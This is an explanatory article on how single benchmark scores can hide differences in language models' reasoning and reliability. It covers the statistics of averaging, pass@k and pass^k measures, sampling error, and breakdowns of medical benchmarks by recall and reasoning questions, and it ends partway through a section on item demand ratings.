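# Whether overall benchmark scores hide weak reasoning and instruction-following in language models

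## What an overall score reports and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers, academics and government testers run benchmarks on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For each benchmark, they usually publish one number, the share of questions the model answered correctly. Public leaderboards rank models by these numbers, and companies consult them when choosing a model. Critics have long complained that one number hides too much. A model might get 90% of a test right and still reason badly about some kinds of problem, or follow an instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next.

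### How a benchmark produces a number

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. The tester sends the model a prompt, which is the text of the item plus any directions about how to answer, and the model writes a reply. A program applies the marking rule and records a 1 or a 0. For essays and other open-ended work, a second language model often does the marking, using a list of criteria. One attempt by a model at one item is called a run. The overall score is the average of the ones and zeros over all items.

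GSM8K is a good example because it is simple. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) compiled school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and designed them so that a bright middle-school student could solve every one. One problem, reproduced in *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), asks how many pounds of lettuce Julie bought if she spent $8 on green lettuce and $6 on red lettuce, both at $2 a pound. The answer is 7. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) scored such problems with a program that extracted the last number in the reply and checked that it exactly matched the reference answer.

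That rule ignores how a model reached its answer. A model that added 8 and 6 and divided by 2 gets the point, and so does a model that guessed 7. A model that reached 7 but then added a remark about a picnic for 12 doesn't get the point.

Instruction-following looks harder to mark, since people disagree about whether a reply has, for example, a funny tone. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using only instructions that a program can check. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of such instruction. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words but does not check the name, so a short reply naming the wrong person passes. This is reasonable enough, since the benchmark tests only whether a model follows instructions.

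Even here, scoring involves choices. If a model is told to end an email with a set postscript and puts it in bold, a plain text comparison fails the reply because of the formatting symbols. Zhou and colleagues therefore computed a strict score and a loose one, and they counted both single instructions and whole prompts. The same GPT-4 replies, collected in November 2023, scored from 76.9% to 85.4% depending on the method.

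The test setup is everything around the model in an evaluation, including the marking program, instructions, tools, retries and length limits. It can change a score by more than the differences people use scores to detect. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Different evaluation software accounted for the gap.

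Many current systems are reasoning models, which write intermediate text before giving an answer. Users can typically adjust how much they write through a setting called reasoning effort. More effort often improves the answers, and it always produces more text to pay for. A model's score is therefore incomplete without the effort setting used in the test.

### Three averages and one omission

The overall score runs together several things that a user might want to know separately.

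An overall score averages over different kinds of question. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, includes one question on the voltage that a loaded transformer needs and another on the instruments of control available to the US Federal Reserve. An engineer would need several minutes of calculation to answer the first, while the second is mostly a matter of having read the textbook, but both add the same amount to the score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly every benchmark has internal divisions of this sort; the mathematics benchmark MATH, for instance, contains algebra, number theory and geometry, with different profiles of difficulty.

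The lettuce problem could be worded in countless ways, and the benchmark contains only one. Anyone who reads a GSM8K score as a measure of skill at arithmetic problems is also assuming that the model would have done about as well, on average, with other wordings.

An overall score also stands in for an average over runs. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on another.

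Testers usually don't compute these last two averages. They run each item once, with one wording, and trust the number of items to smooth out the luck. For runs, this works tolerably well for the total score, because lucky and unlucky attempts mostly cancel over a thousand items, but it doesn't show whether any particular request will succeed every time. For wording, even the total can be skewed, because testers often put every item into the same template, and a template that suits one model badly will make all its answers worse. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, surveyed thirteen benchmarks and found none that separated out the variation due to prompt wording. That variation may still be small. In Messing's own experiment on MMLU, wording by itself made up only 0.5% of the variance, compared with 43.4% for differences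 between items.

An overall accuracy score leaves out cost. Batzner and colleagues give an example from CocoaBench, a benchmark for agents, which are models that work through a task with tools such as a web browser. Two agent programs running GPT-5.4, Codex and OpenClaw, would be tied in a table of accuracies, but Codex was cheaper and on average faster.

Readers usually can't undo any of this from published results. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the measurement, such as the one that controls randomness or the limit on answer length.

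### What "weak reasoning" means in a test that marks only answers

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples, notes that a model that answers correctly may have found the general rule, fitted a rule too closely to the examples, or guessed. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked models to state their rules for similar puzzles. Some of the stated rules worked on every example but missed the idea the puzzle was about, which marking only the final answers would not have revealed.

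Most benchmarks don't collect such explanations, and a model's account of its own method may be inaccurate anyway. In practice, a claim of weak reasoning has to be based on a pattern in the right and wrong answers. For example, four models could each score 80% on the same 50 recall questions and 50 reasoning questions.

- One answers all 50 recall questions correctly and only 30 of the 50 reasoning questions.
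- Another does equally well on both kinds, but changing the names, the numbers or the phrasing makes it lose many of the items it had solved, although the method of solution is the same as before.
- A third has an 80% chance on every item, and so fails any given one about one time in five.
- The last solves the same 80 items on every run and in every wording, and always misses the 20 hardest.

Each of the first three fits something people mean by weak or unreliable reasoning. For the last, part of the test is simply too hard. Its score describes it well, and its user can learn which tasks to avoid giving it. A low score on a difficult new benchmark is evidence of this ordinary kind of limit, and it doesn't show that high scores on other benchmarks failed to reflect real ability.

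The first and last models in the list are harder to distinguish than they appear. Reasoning questions are often harder than recall questions, for both people and machines, so a lower score on them could reflect difficulty alone. A breakdown by kind of question shows where a model fails, but showing that reasoning itself is the problem requires more evidence, such as a comparison with recall questions of matched difficulty.

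### Where the complaint comes from

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, April 2023) argued that summary numbers make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely release the detailed results behind these numbers.

Burnell and colleagues take their leading example from face classification. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial systems that classify photographs of faces as male or female. One of these, Face++, was right 90% of the time, but its error rate was 34.5% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Burnell and colleagues point out that the 90% also depends on who is in the test set. On lighter-skinned faces alone, the same system was right 95.3% of the time, according to the figures in *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru had deliberately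 balanced their photographs, so that darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in them. In IJB-A, an existing collection of faces, the share was 4.4%. In a test on a collection like that, the system's high error rate for darker-skinned women would barely have affected the overall score.

A model's score on a language benchmark likewise rises if the benchmark adds recall questions the model usually answers correctly, or drops reasoning questions it usually gets wrong. Burnell and colleagues cite BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Taking a simple average of its task scores is a choice, even if made by default, to give a task on understanding sports the same weight as one on causal reasoning.

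They asked researchers to break down performance by features of the problem that might affect it, either alongside the summary or in place of it. They also asked researchers to release results item by item, so that outsiders can make breakdowns the original researchers did not think of. An earlier analysis they cite had found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They blamed tight page limits, a culture of competing for the top of the leaderboard, and researchers' fear that others would find flaws in their systems. They acknowledged that labelling items takes work and that dividing a test into small pieces makes chance findings more likely.

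Progress on the second request has been uneven. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) compared models across many tests using average scores, partly because item-level results did not exist for many of the benchmarks they wanted. Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the request in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* and built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

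Jiang and colleagues analysed a task from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests. The task gives the model facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf" and asks what Emily is afraid of. They grouped 1,000 of these items by which models got them right, and the groups lined up with the answers. Nearly all the items in one group had the answer "wolf", and every item in another had the answer "sheep". So the models differed partly in which animals they tended to name, which can't be seen from an overall score on a test meant to measure deduction.

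### Why single scores persist

Evaluators still publish a single number partly because more thorough testing is expensive. Testing each item in five wordings with eight runs apiece takes forty answers instead of one, and Batzner and colleagues estimate that just repeating the evaluations already in their public database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A single number is also easy to put in a table and easy to read.

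An overall score is useful for sorting models into strong, middling and weak, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations (a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting) and found that one underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but the two studies are not quite independent because they drew on the same leaderboard. Some of this pattern reflects release date, which accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor in Zhu's analysis. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a model's score on a held-out benchmark somewhat better than one factor did, at least with the best-fitting statistical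 methods.

This evidence concerns how models rank, however, while the complaint is mostly that scores overstate what users get. Suppose every model on a leaderboard lost ten points when testers reworded the questions. The ranking would stay the same and the correlations between benchmarks would stay high, but every score would still be an overstatement. Zhu's study cannot show whether this happens because, by design, it does not include item-level answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. The guidance accepts mean accuracy for headline comparisons but calls it insufficient on its own.

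The four imaginary models show that a high score can coexist with weak reasoning or unreliable instruction-following. Whether this happens in real models, and to what extent, is an open question. A gap between the overall score and the detailed results counts as evidence only if it comes from the model, and marking rules, small samples and faulty items can also produce gaps. Cobbe and colleagues put the share of GSM8K problems with serious errors at under 2%, which matters when a model scores 97% because those errors could account for much of the remaining 3%. The gap also has to appear in models that people currently use, since findings about older models often don't hold for their successors.

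## The arithmetic of averaging

A benchmark might have 900 recall items and 100 reasoning items. If model X answers 95% of the recall items and 40% of the reasoning items correctly, it gets 855 + 40 = 895 right, or 89.5% overall. If model Y answers 90% and 80% correctly, it gets 810 + 80 = 890 right, or 89.0%. X ranks above Y, though Y solved twice as many reasoning items.

### Weights

An overall score is an average of the scores on groups of items, weighted by each group's share of the test. This holds whenever the groups don't overlap and together cover the whole benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) defines its groups this way. In the example, recall gets nine times the weight of reasoning, perhaps only because recall items were easier to collect. With equal weights, X averages 67.5% and Y 85%.

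The right weighting depends on what the model is for. A company that wants a model for looking up facts should prefer X, and the equal-weight average would mislead it. But X is only 5 points ahead on recall and is 40 behind on reasoning, so it leads overall only while recall items make up more than eight-ninths of the test. Replacing 12 recall items with reasoning items would put Y ahead. Rankings also depend on the mix of questions in real tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which sorts items by subject and skill, found that 29.5% of pairs of models ranked in opposite order on science questions and on questions about art and sports.

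The smaller a group of items is, the worse a model can do on it and still get a high overall score. If reasoning items are a tenth of the test, a model can score 90% without solving any of them, though a model that scores 95% must have solved at least half. If they are half of the test, a model that scores 90% must have solved at least 80% of them. So a high overall score can hide weak reasoning mainly on benchmarks where reasoning items are a small minority.

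### Simpson's paradox and missing answers

X at least led on recall. A model that led on both kinds of item and still failed to lead overall would be a stranger case, an example of what statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with figures from Simpson's 1951 paper. Among men, 8 of 13 recovered with a treatment and 4 of 7 without it. Among women, 12 of 27 recovered with it and 2 of 5 without. The recovery rate was higher with the treatment in both groups, yet overall it was half for both treated patients (20 of 40) and untreated patients (6 of 12). The advantage disappeared because the treated patients were mostly women, the untreated were mostly men, and men recovered more often with or without the treatment.

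When two models answer the same items, their group scores have the same weights in the total, so the overall gap between them is a weighted average of the gaps in the groups. A model that leads in every group must therefore lead overall, and Simpson's paradox can't occur. X's half-point lead over Y is not an example of the paradox, because X would not have it without its lead on recall.

The argument fails when answers are missing. Models refuse some questions, hit the length limit on others and occasionally return nothing. If the tester drops those items from the average, each model ends up with its own mix of items, much as the treated and untreated patients had different mixes of men and women.

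Suppose a test has 500 recall items and 500 reasoning items. Model P answers all of them and gets 90% of the recall items and 60% of the reasoning items right, for an overall score of 75%. Model Q answers all the recall items and gets 88% right, but it answers only 100 of the reasoning items and gets 55 right. Q's score on the 600 items it answered is 82.5% (495 correct), which is 7.5 points higher than P's even though Q was less accurate on both kinds of item.

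One remedy is to mark every missing answer as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, does this so that all models are scored on the same 12,484 items and none can gain by abstaining on hard ones. Under this rule, Q would drop to 49.5%. The rule can also penalize sensible replies. When the testers removed the images from some questions, GPT-5 models occasionally replied that the figure was missing and got no credit.

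Another remedy is to compare models only on items that all of them answered. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, tried this with 17 models, which left 187 of the 222 questions in its main comparison. No score moved by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight places stayed the same. But under this restriction, a model loses credit for a good answer whenever another model left that question blank.

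The items that remain may also be unrepresentative. *JudgeSense* (2026) studied language models that grade other models' output. One model declined a quarter of the items in a relevance-judging task, while another declined none when given identical prompts. Such refusals aren't random, so *JudgeSense* reports worst-case bounds alongside the estimate from answered items. For Q, the bounds would run from 49.5%, if all 400 missing answers were wrong, to 89.5%, if all were right. This range is too wide to be much use, but it accurately reflects what the tester knows.

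### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Averaging also hides differences between single items. A model's replies vary from run to run, so each item has its own probability of success. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presents three programming problems that one version of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt.

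A user who can recognise a working answer can try again after a failure, so the relevant number for that user is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If a single run succeeds with probability p, all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for the item is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over items. Kulal and colleagues used the measure in 2019, and Chen and colleagues made it standard for code, where automatic tests can identify a working program. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

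A customer-service agent has to get each customer's request right the first time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of such agents, therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs of the same prompt succeed. For one item this is p^k, where p is the probability that a single run succeeds, and it is again averaged over items.

Both measures repeat an identical prompt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces reliable@k, which instead uses k different prompts that ask for much the same thing. An item counts only if the model succeeds on all k prompts, and reliable@k is the share of items that count. The prompts may reword the original or change the task slightly, for example by asking for a blog post of "around 450 words" instead of at least 400. With k = 1 and the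 original prompt, reliable@k is ordinary accuracy.

Two of the four imaginary models described earlier show how far these numbers can diverge. The predictable model solves the same 80 of 100 items every time, while the erratic one has a 0.8 chance of solving each item.

| k | pass@k, predictable | pass@k, erratic | pass^k, predictable | pass^k, erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
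| 2 | 80% | 96% | 80% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.97% | 80% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | almost 100% | 80% | 11% |

These two models are the extremes, so any model that averages 80% has a pass^5 between 33% and 80% and a pass@5 between 80% and 99.97%. A tester who runs each item once can't tell where a model falls in those ranges, because both imaginary models would get about 80 items right and 20 wrong.

To get pass^5, the tester has to compute it for each item first and then average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Raising the overall score to the fifth power instead gives 33% for the predictable model as well, which is 47 points too low.

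### Estimating these measures from a limited number of runs

The tester sees only c successes in m runs, not p itself. Running each item k times and checking whether any run passed gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Chen and colleagues instead ran each problem 200 times and used all the runs to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

Their method amounts to considering every possible set of k runs out of the m. Write C(m, k) for the number of such sets. Of these, C(c, k) contain nothing but successes and C(m − c, k) contain nothing but failures. The estimates for one item are then

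- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

and the tester averages them over items. If a model succeeds on 8 of 10 runs and k is 5, there are 252 sets of five runs, 56 of which contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%.

The shortcut of computing (8/10)^5 overestimates, on average, the probability that five runs all succeed. Here it gives 33%, which is correct if the true probability of success is 0.8, but a model with that probability doesn't always succeed in 8 of 10 runs. Sometimes it succeeds in 10 and sometimes in 6, and a lucky count raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it. Over many repetitions of the ten runs, the shortcut averages about 41%, while the counting method averages the true value, 32.8%. Milletarì and Kundu describe the error as reusing runs: the shortcut draws its five runs with replacement, so one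 successful run can count several times. For pass@k, the shortcut's estimate is too low on average.

The formulas assume that the m runs are independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to setting m to the number of test cases for a single program. Passing one test case out of ten isn't the same as producing one working program out of ten. The formulas do apply to reliable@k if c counts successes among m different wordings of the prompt and the tester can treat those wordings as a random sample.

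A model can score zero on an item that it sometimes solves. If it has a one-in-ten chance of solving the item on each run, it will fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time, and its estimated pass@k will then be zero for every k.

### The accessibility profile

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) hold the model, its instructions, its tools and the marking fixed and vary only the wording of each item. They define an item's accessibility as the probability that the model succeeds on a randomly chosen wording of it, and estimate it as the fraction of tested wordings that the model gets right. The list of accessibilities for all the items in a benchmark is the model's accessibility profile.

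They plot the profile as a reliability curve, which shows the share of items whose accessibility is at least each threshold between 0 and 1. The curve can only fall as the threshold rises. Its right-hand end is the reliable share, the proportion of items the model gets right under every wording. Its left-hand end, just above zero, is what Faghih and colleagues call the latent share, the proportion it gets right under at least one wording. If the benchmark's original wording is among those tested, ordinary accuracy must lie between the two. Testing more wordings can only lower the reliable share and raise the latent share, so neither means much without the number of wordings tested.

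The area under the reliability curve equals the mean accessibility. For example, five items with accessibilities 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have a mean of 0.6. Each item can be drawn as a horizontal strip one-fifth high that starts at zero and is as long as its accessibility. When the strips are stacked with the longest at the bottom, their outline is the reliability curve, because the height of the stack at any threshold is the share of items that reach it. The area of the stack is the sum of the lengths divided by five, which is the mean. The formal proof replaces the stack with an integral.

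Equal averages therefore mean equal areas, but the curves can have different shapes. If the two imaginary models behaved across wordings as they do across runs, the predictable model's curve would be flat at 80%, while the erratic model's would stay at 100% up to a threshold of 0.8 and then drop to zero. The area under each curve would be 0.8.

Faghih and colleagues define two measures on the profile. Access@k is the chance of at least one success in k randomly drawn wordings, the counterpart of pass@k, and their version of reliable@k is the chance that all k succeed. For an item of accessibility a, these are 1 − (1 − a)^k and a^k. At k = 2 they add up to 2a − a² + a² = 2a. Averaged over the benchmark, Access@2 and reliable@2 always sum to twice the mean, so of two models with the same mean, the one that is ahead on reliable@2 is behind on Access@2 by exactly the same amount. (In the table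 above, 80 + 80 and 96 + 64 both make 160.)

For larger k the sum is no longer fixed, and a model could in principle be ahead on both reliable@k and Access@k. The main proposition of Faghih and colleagues rules this out when two models have the same mean and their curves cross once. The model whose curve is lower to the left of the crossing and higher to the right then does at least as well as the other on reliable@k, and no better on Access@k, for every k.

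They prove it with a standard result on comparing distributions that have the same mean, but comparing areas also shows why it holds. Reliable@k is the area under the reliability curve with each part weighted by k·t^(k − 1), where t is the threshold, so the weights grow from left to right. The unweighted areas are equal, so the model gains exactly as much area to the right of the crossing as it loses to the left. The weights are higher on the right, so its weighted area can't be smaller than the other model's. For Access@k the weights shrink from left to right, so its weighted area can't be larger.

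Two curves with equal areas must cross unless they are identical. If they cross more than once, the proposition doesn't apply and the order can change with k. If one curve is higher throughout, that model is better on every measure. The proposition matters in practice because near-ties with a single crossing do not seem to be rare. Faghih and colleagues found that Access@5 and reliable@5 disagreed for about half of the near-tied pairs they tested.

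They also split the mean into two factors, repeatability and breadth. Repeatability is the probability that a success on one wording of an item is followed by a success on another, and it equals reliable@2 divided by the mean. Breadth is the mean divided by repeatability. The predictable model has a repeatability of 1 and a breadth of 0.8, while the erratic model has a repeatability of 0.8 and a breadth of 1.

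The shape also affects the number of attempts needed. An item with accessibility a takes 1/a attempts on average to solve, so two items at 1 and 0.25 take an average of 2.5 attempts per item. An item at their mean accessibility of 0.625 would take an average of 1.6.

### Sampling noise

Every score so far has been treated as exact, but a benchmark contains only some of the items it might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool and so estimates how far a score would typically move with a different draw. This is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n independent items. At 80% accuracy, it is about 1.3 points on 1,000 items and 5.7 points on 50. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 77.5% to 82.5% on the full test and from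 69% to 91% on a group of 50.

By this standard, model X's 0.5-point lead is weak evidence that it is the better model. The standard error of the difference between two separately tested models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 1.4 points. When both models have answered the same items, Miller recommends comparing them item by item, because models tend to miss the same items and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the correlation between their marks were 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 1 point, still twice the lead. The 40-point gap on the 100 reasoning items has a standard error of about 6 points even without item-by-item comparison, so it can't plausibly be due to chance.

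Breaking scores down by category, however, can make chance variation look like a weakness. If a 1,000-item benchmark has 20 categories of 50 items and a model's true accuracy is 80% in each, its lowest category score will be about 69% on average. The model will seem to have an 11-point weakness in that category when it has none.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that ranking models on a leaderboard favours those that got lucky, even if each model's score is unbiased. If ten models all had a true accuracy of 80% on 1,000 items and their errors were independent, the top score would be about 82% on average. The real effect is smaller because models that take the same test have partly correlated errors.

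Questions often come in groups, too, and the simple formula then underestimates the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Running each item more often reduces only one of the two parts of the squared standard error, the part from chance variation between runs of the same item. The other part comes from differences between items. Adding items reduces both. On 100 items with one run per item, the predictable and the erratic model both have a standard error of 4 points. With five runs per item, the erratic model's falls to 1.8, but the predictable model's stays at 4 because it gives the same answers on every run.

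Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5. Extra runs establish how well a model does on those 20 tasks, but not how it would do on others.

An 80% score fits the predictable model, the erratic model and everything in between, and arithmetic can't say which of them real models resemble.

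## Re-analysis of scores by kind of question

The easiest way to learn more about a real model is to re-score answers it has already given. In a subset breakdown, a tester sorts a benchmark's items into kinds, such as recall and reasoning, and scores each kind separately. The hard part is deciding what the kinds are and which items belong to each.

### Labelling the items

The tester should choose the kinds of question before looking at the scores, because in any large test a model will do badly on some group of items by chance. Someone then has to label each item by kind. Expert labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers often train a classifier on a sample that experts have labelled, or give a language model written instructions for labelling all the items. In either case a person should check some of the labels, and the published result should give the number of items in each group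 and the group's score with its standard error.

Random labelling errors make the gap between two kinds of question look smaller than it is. Suppose a model gets 80% of recall items and 60% of reasoning items right, but a fifth of the items in each group belong in the other. The recall group then scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76% and the reasoning group scores 64%, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. More generally, if a share e of each group is mislabelled at random, the gap shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true size.

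Systematic labelling errors are worse because they can create a gap where none exists. If a labeller tends to call hard items "reasoning", every model will look weak at reasoning, even one that has trouble only with hard items.

### Recall and reasoning in medical exams

Medical benchmarks mix the two kinds of question. One question asks which movement is most associated with athletic pubalgia, an overuse injury. Another asks how best to treat a mechanic who became short of breath while repairing a plowing tractor and has wheezing and contracted pupils. The solver first has to work out from the symptoms that a pesticide has probably poisoned the mechanic.

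Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, separated knowledge questions from reasoning questions across 11 benchmarks. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, as a classifier on MedXpertQA, a difficult benchmark whose roughly 2,450 questions came with expert labels. On 100 questions held back from training, the classifier matched the original labels 81% of the time, about as often as a medical expert who labelled the same questions (79%). A crude rule based only on the number of words reached 72%. On 100 questions from the other benchmarks, the classifier and an expert agreed on 85%.

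The classifier labeled only 32.8% of the 12,609 questions as reasoning-heavy. The share ranged from 4% in the medical part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 98% in MedBullets. This result is useful because developers often cite these benchmarks as evidence of medical reasoning.

All the models did worse on the reasoning questions than on the knowledge questions. HuatuoGPT-o1, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, scored 56.9% on knowledge and 44.8% on reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini, the strongest model tested, scored 77.0% and 68.9%.

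Most of this gap, however, seems to come from the mix of benchmarks. MedXpertQA is very hard for every model, and it supplies 40% of the reasoning questions but only 9% of the knowledge questions. Within MedXpertQA, o4-mini did slightly better on reasoning (45.0%) than on knowledge (41.7%). It also did better on reasoning across the other ten benchmarks combined, by about 86% to 81%. Yet its overall reasoning score was eight points lower than its overall knowledge score. This is Simpson's paradox, which can arise here because the comparison is between two sets of questions with different mixes of benchmarks, rather than between two models on the same questions.

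Thapa and colleagues published scores for each benchmark, which make it possible to correct for this. The last two columns below weight the scores for both kinds of question by each benchmark's share of the reasoning questions. They leave out MedBullets, which has only seven knowledge questions in each of its two versions.

| Model | Knowledge, as published | Reasoning, as published | Knowledge, same mix | Reasoning, same mix |
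|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 65.3% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 62.4% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 36.0% | 33.0% | 34.2% |

Gaps of 8 to 14 points fall to about one point, and the sign changes for two of the four models. The "knowledge" questions in MedXpertQA may be hard because they also need reasoning. If so, the labels don't isolate reasoning, and the published gap can't measure it.

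Thapa and colleagues also started each model's reply with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, to see whether it would recover. o4-mini was unaffected, but the overall score of MedReason, a smaller medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. They report that scores fell more on reasoning questions, which is true for most models when the drop is measured relative to the original score. In percentage points, MedReason's score fell slightly more on knowledge questions (26.8) than on reasoning questions (24.4). The test is good evidence that some small medical models are easy to mislead, but weaker evidence that this affects reasoning questions more than knowledge questions.

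*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because all of its 32,603 questions come from French medical exams. GPT-4o labelled each question as "understanding" or "reasoning". In a manual check of 858 labels, 72 (8.4%) were clearly wrong. For the multiple-choice test sets, Bazoge kept only questions that three small models had all failed. This removes the easy questions of both kinds and so partly matches the two kinds for difficulty.

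On questions with a single right answer, GPT-4o still scored lower on reasoning (54.6%) than on understanding (65.0%). o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, had a smaller gap, with 70.6% on reasoning and 74.8% on understanding. Bazoge paired three reasoning models with comparable ordinary ones and found that the reasoning models gained 10.7 points on reasoning questions and 4.0 on understanding questions. The larger gain on reasoning questions is roughly what one would expect if the labels do capture something about reasoning.

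The gaps between understanding and reasoning scores were wider on questions that required a short written answer. Another language model marked these answers out of 100. GPT-4o scored 77.4 on understanding and 63.8 on reasoning, while o3 scored 87.4 and 79.1. Bazoge had not filtered these questions for difficulty. The reference answers to the reasoning questions were also longer, which probably gave models more ways to lose marks.

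Bazoge's average gap over all models and tasks, 5.1 points, is less informative than these individual figures because a model that gets almost nothing right can't show much of a gap. Five of the models scored below the 20% that guessing would earn on the five-option questions, and several of the smaller reasoning models hit the length limit before finishing.

The strongest models in these two studies date from spring 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. On this evidence, models of that time had a moderate weakness on medical reasoning questions, which was smaller in models trained to reason.

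### Where step-by-step answers help

A breakdown can also show which kinds of question benefit from a method such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to work step by step before answering. By 2024 many researchers assumed that this helped with almost any kind of reasoning.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers of scores with and without step-by-step answers, and ran 14 models on 20 datasets both ways. In the published comparisons, answering step by step raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as following a procedure, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8. In the researchers' own experiments, step-by-step answers also barely improved scores on commonsense questions and reading comprehension, which are often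 called reasoning tasks.

Step-by-step answers raised the overall score on MMLU. Sprague and colleagues split the benchmark's questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response, and found that as much as 95% of the gain came from the questions with an equals sign. On the others, answering directly was almost as accurate.

The split is clever and takes no extra work, but it breaks the rule about choosing features beforehand in one respect, because it uses the model's response, which is part of what the experiment measures. A history question goes into the "equals sign" group only if the model writes an equation, so the groups differ partly in how the model behaved, not just in the questions themselves. The split shows where the gain occurs, but it is less useful for deciding in advance which questions need a step-by-step answer.

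Sprague and colleagues also examined why the gain was so concentrated. They had models turn a problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then carry it out in different ways. Step-by-step text improved results mainly by helping models do the computation in the plan, while having the plan alone accounted for little of the improvement. An ordinary program that executed the same plan usually did better than models working through it step by step.

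The finding has held up less well for models trained to reason at length, which began to appear in late 2024. The gains in *MediQAl* were on clinical questions, few of which resemble algebra. Even with prompting, the pattern doesn't always hold. When Thapa and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to work step by step, its knowledge score rose by 8.5 points and its reasoning score by only 4.7. The difference is about as large after matching the mix of benchmarks. Either some "knowledge" questions are easier to answer with a little reasoning, or a small model can make little use of extra steps on the hardest cases.

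### Rating what each item demands

A single label has trouble with a question that requires several things at once. The mechanic's case takes reading, medical knowledge and inference, each to some degree. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", replaces the label with a set of ratings. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced it, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. (This is not the Zhou of IFEval.)

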